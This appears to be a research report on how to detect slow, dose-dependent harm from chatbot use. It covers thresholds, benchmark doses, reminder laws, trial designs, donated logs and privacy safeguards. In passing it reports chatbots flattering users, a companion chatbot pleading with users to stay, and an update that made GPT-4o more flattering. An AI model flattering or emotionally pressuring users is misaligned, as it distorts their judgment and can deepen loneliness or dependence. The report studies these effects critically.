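| 1,000 | 5, 10 and 20 hours | None of those tested | 4.4 hours |

The smallest trial would suggest that ten hours a week is safe, although ten hours doubles the rate of loneliness.

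The benchmark dose in the last column corrects this problem. Researchers choose an amount of harm, here an extra five percentage points. They fit a curve to all the results and read off the dose that causes that much harm, which is five hours in this example. They then use the lower end of its confidence interval as the starting point for a limit. Having less data widens the interval and lowers the starting point, so a small study no longer makes an exposure look safer.

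*Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data*, from the European Food Safety Authority, recommends benchmark doses over no-effect doses and notes that no experiment can prove the complete absence of an effect. A benchmark dose causes some harm by definition, so it is not a threshold. Its value depends on the type of curve researchers fit, especially if they have to extend the curve below the lowest dose tested.

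### Why personal thresholds need not add up to a common one

Everyone could have a personal threshold without there being any amount of use that is safe for all. Suppose people's thresholds are spread around a median of ten hours a week. They follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. With a geometric standard deviation of 2.5, about two thirds of people have thresholds between 4 and 25 hours (10 divided by 2.5 and 10 times 2.5). The share harmed at *x* hours is

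Φ(ln(*x* / 10) / ln 2.5),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. At one hour a week, this is about 0.6% of people. It is 4% at two hours, 22% at five and 50% at ten.

A regulator willing to accept harm to 5% of these people would set the limit at 2.2 hours a week, and one willing to accept harm to only 1% would set it at 1.2 hours. No limit above zero would protect everyone, even though each person has an amount that is safe for them.

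Researchers disagree about whether such differences between people also make the overall curve a straight line. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* treats a straight line at low doses as the practical result of people having different thresholds. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* rejects this. The objection holds in the invented population, where doubling use from one hour to two makes the share harmed more than six times as large. On a straight line, the share would only double.

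*State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* gives another reason to expect a straight line. An exposure may add to causes that are already present. Suppose everyone in the invented population already has stress equivalent to five hours of chatbot use, so 22% are over their threshold before they use a chatbot.

| Hours of use a week | Share harmed with no other causes | Extra share harmed with other causes present |
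|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 3.2 percentage points |
| 1 | 0.6% | 6.4 percentage points |
| 2 | 4% | 12.4 percentage points |

The values in the last column rise in nearly a straight line because many people are already near their limit, and each small addition pushes more of them over it. Loneliness has many causes, including bereavement, moving house and losing a job. If chatbot use adds to loneliness in the same way, even light use could harm some people. A harm that only chatbots can cause would follow the much flatter curve in the middle column.

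### Which shapes fit the evidence on chatbots?

Existing studies cannot show whether harm rises steadily with use, begins only above a threshold, or occurs at high use while low use is beneficial. To tell these patterns apart, researchers would have to randomly assign people to several amounts of use, including low ones. None of the trials lasting several weeks assigned hours of use this way. Comparing users with non-users gives only two data points, which all three patterns can fit.

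Surveys and logs cover a wider range of use, but people chose how much they used AI. Among Character.AI users, more intensive use went with higher well-being, except when it involved companionship. In the trial where people gave up AI for two weeks, the effect on loneliness did not depend on how many minutes they usually spent using it. These results don't support the idea that harm rises steadily with hours of use for the average user, but they are compatible with a threshold that only a few people exceed.

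Detecting harm from light use would require very large samples. If 10% of people would be lonely anyway and an hour of use a week adds 0.6 percentage points, a trial would need about 40,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Researchers know more about how a chatbot's friendliness affects people than about how hours of use do. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots with five levels of friendliness and found that attachment peaked at a moderate level. But friendliness changes what each reply is like, while longer use means more replies and less time for other things, even if the chatbot is completely neutral.

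Multiplying a chatbot's friendliness by hours of use may be a poor way to measure exposure, because attachment peaked at moderate friendliness. The calculation would count one hour with a very friendly chatbot the same as two hours with one half as friendly. Researchers who multiply radon concentration by time spent underground have a similar difficulty, since the same total does more harm when a miner receives it slowly.

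A limit on hours could therefore miss an important change in what users are exposed to. Someone who used ChatGPT for half an hour a day would have stayed under any plausible limit both before and after OpenAI's April 2025 update made it more flattering.

### Reminders after three hours

New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction (though not more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Only for users the company knows are minors, it requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break.

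Neither law limits use, because people can dismiss the reminder and carry on. New York's reminder doesn't mention time. It addresses the risk that users will forget they are talking to a machine, which is a different problem from spending too long with one. Neither provision includes evidence for choosing three hours.

Companies have chosen other intervals. Character.AI began notifying users after an hour of continuous use, and in late 2025 it capped open-ended chats for under-18s at two hours a day before ending them. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions, but did not say how long a session had to be before it suggested one.

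The rules' measure of use is also poorly suited to slow harm. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night might never see a three-hour reminder, yet their 14 hours a week would exceed the thresholds of 64% of people in the invented population. Someone who has one three-hour conversation a week would see the reminder, although only 9% of people have thresholds that low.

None of the multi-week trials tested whether reminders help, and most participants would never have chatted long enough to trigger one. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month of conversations totaled about three hours, the length of one reminder interval.

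The closest evidence on suggesting breaks to users is an experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, in which a warning banner made no clear difference to how far a flattering chatbot convinced people that they had been right. That warning was about flattery and the conversations were short, so a suggestion to take a break might work differently. It could interrupt a habit even if it changed nobody's mind. It could also be useless to people who have learned to click it away, or unwelcome to someone in distress who has nobody else to talk to at the time.

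Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human can help only if they have lost sight of that. This may apply to some of the users with delusions who came to believe their chatbot was sentient. It applies less to the people who campaigned for OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, since they knew they were asking a company to bring back a product.

### Acting before anyone knows the threshold

The radium dial workers are the best argument for acting early. Martinez and colleagues describe how one company gave workers cloths for shaping their brushes in 1919, then took them away because they wasted paint. A dentist publicly reported a case of "radium jaw" in a dial painter in 1923. Many workplaces reported banning lip-pointing (shaping the brush with the lips) around 1925, and estimated radium intakes were much lower after 1926. Nobody knew the threshold for bone cancer at the time, and researchers are still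 studying the same workers a century later. If workplaces had waited for an answer, many more women would have swallowed radium.

The ban also worked without limiting how many hours anyone painted, because it removed the practice that put radium into people's mouths. The nearest equivalent for chatbots would be to reduce flattery or to stop a companion chatbot from pleading with users to stay. These changes would protect people who use a chatbot for ten minutes a day as well as those who use it for five hours, and the programmer could still work with one all day.

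But the comparison makes the case look stronger than it is. Doctors could see the damage to dial painters' jaws, while the average effects in chatbot trials have been small or absent. Lip-pointing also had no benefit for the worker's health, whereas a strict time limit on chatbots could take away tutoring, practical help or comfort. Some people would also switch to a product without a limit.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) gradually became an expectation that companies would make every available reduction, however small the benefit. (The whole proposed rule would save the industry a modest amount, estimated at about $9.5 million a year.) A similar requirement for chatbot use would have the same problem, and it would be harder to justify because an hour of use may do someone good.

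An official number can also mislead. If parents take the three-hour reminder to mean that two hours a day is safe, they may worry less about a teenager who spends those two hours asking a chatbot whether life is worth living.

The case for acting now is much stronger for some measures than for others. Reducing unwarranted flattery would take little away from users and would be worth doing even if flattery caused no slow harm, because flattery also makes answers less accurate. Break reminders are easy to add and remove, so weak evidence may be enough to justify trying them. A compulsory cap on adults' hours would need much better evidence, including some sign that the harm depends on the number of hours.

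## What would a study able to detect slow harm need?

The number of people needed to detect a slow harm depends mainly on how quickly the effect of each session fades. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups of equal size, at the usual threshold for significance, a trial needs about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people in each group. If the effect is half as large, the trial needs four times as many people.

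Suppose one session with a chatbot shifts an outcome, such as satisfaction with friends, by 0.01 standard deviations. A one-session trial would need about 157,000 people per group to detect that shift. A longer trial might need far fewer, because the shifts can add up. The table shows how many people a 100-session trial would need if a fixed share of the accumulated effect fades before each new session.

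| Share that fades between sessions | Shift after 100 sessions | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 16 |
| 1% | 0.63 | About 40 |
| 10% | 0.10 | About 1,600 |
| 50% | 0.02 | About 39,000 |

If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades with each session, the shift reaches 90% of its maximum after 22 sessions. The remaining 78 of 100 sessions add very little, so it would be better to spend the money on more participants than on more months. If almost nothing fades, more months would be the better use of the money.

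The timing of the last measurement also matters. If sessions are daily and the effect keeps fading by a tenth each day after they end, only about half of it will remain a week later. A trial that measured it then would need almost 7,000 people per group instead of 1,600.

Researchers can measure how much an effect fades fairly cheaply by going back to people from earlier trials. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a September 2026 follow-up that invited everyone the persuaders had talked to in four experiments. For the first two experiments, a median of ten months had passed since the conversation.

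The difference between two groups can shrink because the control group catches up, even if the effect has not worn off. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot were still less distressed than a control group a month later (*d* = −0.26), but the difference was smaller than after a week. Among people who answered both surveys, distress fell by another 1.5 points in the chatbot group and 2.6 points in the control group. The control group may have been catching up, although the difference between these two changes could be due to chance.

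### A year of chatbot use and teenage depression

Parikh and colleagues outline a 12-month study of depression in teenagers but leave much of the design open. One way to complete the design is to emulate a randomised trial, called the target trial. The table gives one possible target trial.

| Part of the design | Possible choice |
|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Teenagers aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression, a current score below 11 on the depression questionnaire and little personal use of chatbots so far |
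| What researchers compare | At least five hours a week of personal conversation with a chatbot, or less than one hour (both groups may use AI for schoolwork) |
| When follow-up starts | The day an eligible teenager begins one of these patterns |
| What researchers measure | Depression, loneliness, sleep and time with friends every month, and chatbot use every day from phone logs |
| What counts as a new episode | A score of at least 11 or a clinical diagnosis within 12 months |

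Parikh and colleagues exclude only teenagers with an earlier diagnosis. Also excluding those with high depression scores prevents researchers from counting existing, undiagnosed depression as a new case.

Researchers can easily choose the wrong date to start counting harm. Suppose they define heavy users as teenagers who used a chatbot five hours a week for six months, but count depression from the first day. A girl who became depressed in the second month and stopped using the chatbot would not qualify as a heavy user. Her depression would not be counted among heavy users, so heavy use would look safer than it was. Researchers can avoid this by classifying teenagers by their use at the start and counting every case of depression that follows. If some teenagers later change their use, marginal structural models can help adjust for the reasons they changed.

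To find out whether harm builds up, researchers also need to compare monthly rates of new cases, because the gap in total cases can grow even when the monthly risk is constant. Suppose teenagers who are light users have a constant 1% chance of becoming depressed each month, and heavy users a constant 1.5% chance. After one month, the groups differ by half a percentage point. After 12 months, 11.4% of light users and 16.6% of heavy users have had an episode, so the gap is about ten times as large, although the twelfth month of use was no more dangerous than the first. Evidence of build-up would be a widening gap in the monthly rate among teenagers who are still well.

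Even that rate can mislead. If the most vulnerable heavy users become depressed early, those who have not yet had an episode are hardier, and the group's monthly rate may fall while each person's risk rises. It therefore helps to keep collecting depression scores from everyone, including those who have had an episode.

If 10% of light users and 12% of heavy users had an episode within the year, a trial would need about 3,800 teenagers per group, or about 5,100 if a quarter dropped out. A study that imitates a trial would usually need more, because few teenagers may choose heavy use and reweighting makes estimates less precise.

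Some problems would remain in a study of this size. Parikh and colleagues point out that the effect of the chatbot is hard to separate from that of giving up other activities. If teenagers lose sleep because they chat at night, making the chatbot less flattering may not help them. Comparing them with teenagers who spend the same hours on video games would give some idea of how much the conversations themselves matter. A chatbot might also encourage heavy users to see a doctor, which would raise the number of diagnoses without making more teenagers depressed. Researchers should therefore report questionnaire scores and diagnoses separately. To check for confounders they have missed, they could compare the groups on something chatbots are very unlikely to cause, such as hay fever.

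### Delaying access

A study could ask a random half of its teenage participants to wait before they start using a chatbot. This is easier to justify than assigning teenagers to spend five hours a week with a chatbot that might make them depressed.

The largest experiment of this kind now funded is about smartphones. The Huo Family Foundation (2026) announced a grant in January for ONSET Mobile, a project led by Adam Hampshire of King's College London. His team plans to recruit about 800 children, ask a randomly chosen half to delay getting their first smartphone by about six months, and follow both groups for 24 months. The team will also follow more than 40,000 children from an existing British cohort and record their use of social media and AI.

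With 400 children per group and no dropout, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. But that difference would reflect everything that comes with getting a smartphone earlier, and the trial alone could not show how much of it came from AI. Once the second group also had phones, any remaining difference would show the effect of starting earlier, but not whether continued use does harm.

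Such differences can last. *Waiting for Help* (2026) studied psychological support for young adults whose parents had misused alcohol or drugs. Those who had to wait for support improved once they got it, but two to three years later they had still not caught up with those offered it at once. If chatbots turned out to be good for teenagers, a delayed-access trial would likewise withhold a benefit from those who had to wait.

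Researchers can randomly assign some existing AI users to take a break, as Zhao and colleagues did. This can reveal harms that go away when people stop using AI, but it would miss a lasting harm, because both groups would still have it at the end.

### Using product changes as experiments

Parikh and colleagues suggest using changes in regulation or in a product's safety filters as natural experiments, in which something other than the researchers changes people's exposure. A staggered release would work in the same way. Suppose a company gives its chatbot a memory in one country in January and in another in July. Between December and June, average loneliness rises from 40 to 44 in the first country and from 42 to 44 in the second. The estimated effect of the release is

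(44 − 40) − (44 − 42) = 2 points.

This calculation, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that loneliness would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the new feature. Researchers can check whether loneliness followed similar trends in the two countries before the feature was introduced, but not whether those trends would have stayed similar without it.

Monthly surveys could show whether the effect grew. However, the effect would also seem to grow if more people switched on the memory feature each month, even if the feature affected each of them only once. Researchers would therefore need to know when each person started using it.

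A company could remove most of this doubt by choosing at random which users get a feature first. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to use an AI with or without memory for five days, and found that memory did not make them significantly more likely to regret what they had shared or decided (*d* = 0.08). The same comparison over a year would be far more informative about slow harm.

Ordinary updates are less useful as natural experiments. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) links reviews of the Character AI app to the version live when each was posted. This shows how opinion shifted between versions, but people choose whether to write a review, and no group was randomly kept on the old version for comparison. An OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o more flattering, but the company began to withdraw it after three days, too soon to show anything about harm that takes months.

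### Donated chat logs

In many countries, people can ask a company for their own data and pass it on to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected conversation histories from 300 people this way, using the right of access in European data protection law, and then surveyed them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) uses the histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, going back to the day each person opened their account.

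With donated usage logs, researchers can study years of past exposure without waiting years to record it, and they can test different ways of weighting old and recent use. But they can't tell from a log how lonely its owner was two years ago. To study how people change, they have to survey donors repeatedly, starting when they donate, and ask them for updated logs.

Many participants drop out. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that of 2,884 ChatGPT users in an earlier study, 767 completed it and donated their history. When researchers contacted those 767 again, they received 425 histories, about 15% of the original 2,884. At that rate, getting two donations each from 3,200 people would require starting with about 22,000. The people who refuse may also be those with the most troubling conversations.

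Donated logs also leave out important details. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on 553 donated conversations from Replika and Character.AI. The researchers kept 145 after removing very short ones and roleplay unconnected with the user's real identity. The logs did not record how users or companies had configured each character, so the researchers could not tell which settings had produced a reply. They added a study in which 110 people talked to a chatbot with known settings once a week for four weeks.

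### Adding questions to national cohorts

Adding questions about AI to a study that already follows people costs less than starting a new one. RAND did this for *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). In November 2025, it used its American Youth Panel to ask 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 about using chatbots for mental health advice. RAND could measure change by asking the panel the same questions again.

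The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, a large American cohort, surveys the same young people repeatedly. *Prospective Associations Between Early Adolescent Problematic Screen Use, Mental Health, Sleep* (2026) used its data to test whether addiction-like screen use at age 11 or 12 was associated with depression, poor sleep and substance use a year later. Cohorts that began before late 2022 also provide a baseline, because they recorded participants' mental health before any of them could have used ChatGPT.

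General cohort studies usually measure use too crudely to estimate a dose. The TECHWISE Study is closer to what the target trial needs. It enrols about 1,200 people aged 10 to 17 each year, tracks their smartphone use minute by minute for three months and measures depression monthly. A Huo-funded team at Berkeley will analyse its data to study social media, but the same method would suit research on chatbots if the tracking lasted longer.

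The most ambitious plan is AIR's *The AI Century Study*, which aims to follow American children and their families for 100 years through surveys, interviews and records of education, employment and health. It could detect harms that take longer to appear than any trial will last. But AIR describes the study as non-experimental, so the children who use AI most will differ from the others in many ways, and following them for longer will not remove those differences.

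The four approaches have different strengths:

| Approach | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed access | Separates cause from selection | The delay is short, and people may not stick to it |
| Staggered release | Covers very many people in ordinary use | Depends on how the company releases the feature |
| Donated logs with surveys | Records exposure in detail, back to the first session | Few people donate, and donors are unusual |
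| Questions in existing cohorts | Covers years at low cost | Measures use crudely and assigns nothing at random |

An efficient plan would follow a cohort to see which groups seem to get worse and run a trial within that cohort to test whether AI is the reason.

### Companies hold the records

Parikh and colleagues note that AI companies control the data needed to study their own products, and they call for compulsory data sharing and independent audits. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised a family's lawyers in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, says that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

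The group cites Sentinel, the American drug regulator's safety system, as one example from another field. Hospitals and insurers keep their own records and return only the answers to researchers' questions. A similar system for chatbots would work well for questions about use, such as how many people double their hours within three months, but less well for questions about harm, because a chatbot company doesn't know who later received a diagnosis. To study harm, researchers would need participants' permission to link a summary of their use to surveys or medical records.

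### Hardly anyone is unexposed

People who still don't use AI are becoming a poor comparison group. In *The New Homework Helper, Counselor And Friend?*, Hews (2026) reports on a Common Sense Media (2026) survey of 1,204 American children, in which 86% of those aged 9 to 17 used or interacted with AI and nearly one in four did so every day. Among American adults, Parikh and colleagues found that 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a university degree, so comparing users with non-users partly means comparing people with different levels of education.

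Researchers can instead compare different amounts or kinds of use. Most of the children in the survey did not use AI daily, and many who did may never have discussed anything personal with it. A trial can also give every participant a chatbot and vary only how much the chatbot flatters, though this design would miss any harm that all versions cause.

### The chatbot changes during the study

A researcher can keep the exposure constant by running an open model, as Kirk and colleagues did, but after two years the results would describe a chatbot few people still used.

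For long studies, it makes more sense to let the product change and keep a record of its behaviour. Researchers could send the same test messages to each new version and score the replies for flattery. Li and colleagues want companies to report the configuration they tested, including memory settings and system instructions, because these can change how the same model behaves. A trial can also randomly assign some participants an instruction that stays in place through updates, such as one telling the chatbot to question the user's account of a quarrel. The two groups would then differ in the same way throughout, although the size of the difference might vary between versions.

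### Privacy

A study of slow harm would need to protect privacy, because a year of someone's conversations may expose their illnesses, their affairs and the secrets of people who never agreed to take part. Even with names removed, other details can identify a person or reveal things they did not mean to share. Li and colleagues warn that such research must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and recommend collecting little data, keeping it briefly and asking for consent.

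Consent given once may not cover what a person writes ten months later. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants change their minds about what they share as the study goes on. They also suggest adding random noise to data before it leaves the user's device. For example, a phone could report truthfully whether its owner discussed suicide that week with a probability of 75% and give the opposite answer otherwise. No single report would be reliable, but researchers could still work out the approximate share for the group:

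true share = (reported share − 0.25) / 0.5.

This protection makes the estimates less precise, so a study that used it would need more participants.

Another compromise is to publish scores without the text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* shares measures computed from its conversations but only 24 example transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow the other transcripts to be shared because they often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Other researchers can therefore rerun the statistics but cannot check most of the scores against the conversations.

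Long-running cohort studies must also control who uses their data later. After *The New York Times* reported in January 2026 on misuse of data from the ABCD Study, the study told families that scientists who want access must now complete training, work at an approved institution and have no record of misuse.

### When to stop a trial

A trial of a suspected harm needs a stopping rule that protects individual participants. If a participant reports suicidal thoughts or a sharp rise in depression, a clinician contacts them and the researchers end their exposure to the AI. The rule will make severe harm rarer in the trial than in ordinary life, so the trial will understate how common such harm is.

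The second safeguard protects the whole group. An independent committee compares the groups at fixed dates and stops the trial if one is clearly doing worse. Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If the committee checks five times and uses the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05 each time, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a significant difference when none exists. Requiring *p* < 0.016 at each check lowers that chance to about 5%.

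Neither rule protects much against delayed harm, because the harm may not appear until exposure ends. Researchers should therefore keep following participants after the last session, and favor trials that delay or reduce exposure, or make the chatbot less flattering, over trials that increase use.

### Should products wait for the evidence?

Long studies are expensive. Zhao and colleagues paid people $40 a week to give up AI. At that rate, keeping 1,600 people off it for a year would cost about $3.3 million in payments alone, nearly four times the $880,000 average of the Huo Family Foundation's 20 grants.

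Li and colleagues think the main objection to such research is that it is costly and could delay useful systems. They answer that the evidence required should be in proportion to the role a product claims and how plausibly it could do harm. A tool for one isolated task would need much less evidence than a chatbot that remembers its users and advises them for years. They don't ask companies to rule out every long-term harm before release, and they would allow easily reversed safeguards while better evidence comes in.

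Some products with ambitious claims still have weak evidence. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* criticises the release of many AI mental health tools before rigorous research, and calls for more randomised trials and population studies. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults who used a chatbot for up to 12 months. The chatbot was made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations by the tenth week. But all the participants had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety when they joined, and the study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have recovered without the chatbot.

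The weak point in the proposal by Li and colleagues is that the stricter standard depends on what a company claims about its product. A company could avoid the standard by calling its product a general assistant, even if a million people a week used it for comfort. The standard should also depend on how people use the product.

A year-long trial before every release would be impractical, since developers may replace a model before its trial ends. A better approach would be to run long trials of features that persist across models, such as flattery and memory, without delaying launches for them. Each new model would then only have to be checked for those features before release, and surveys of a random sample of users would continue afterwards.
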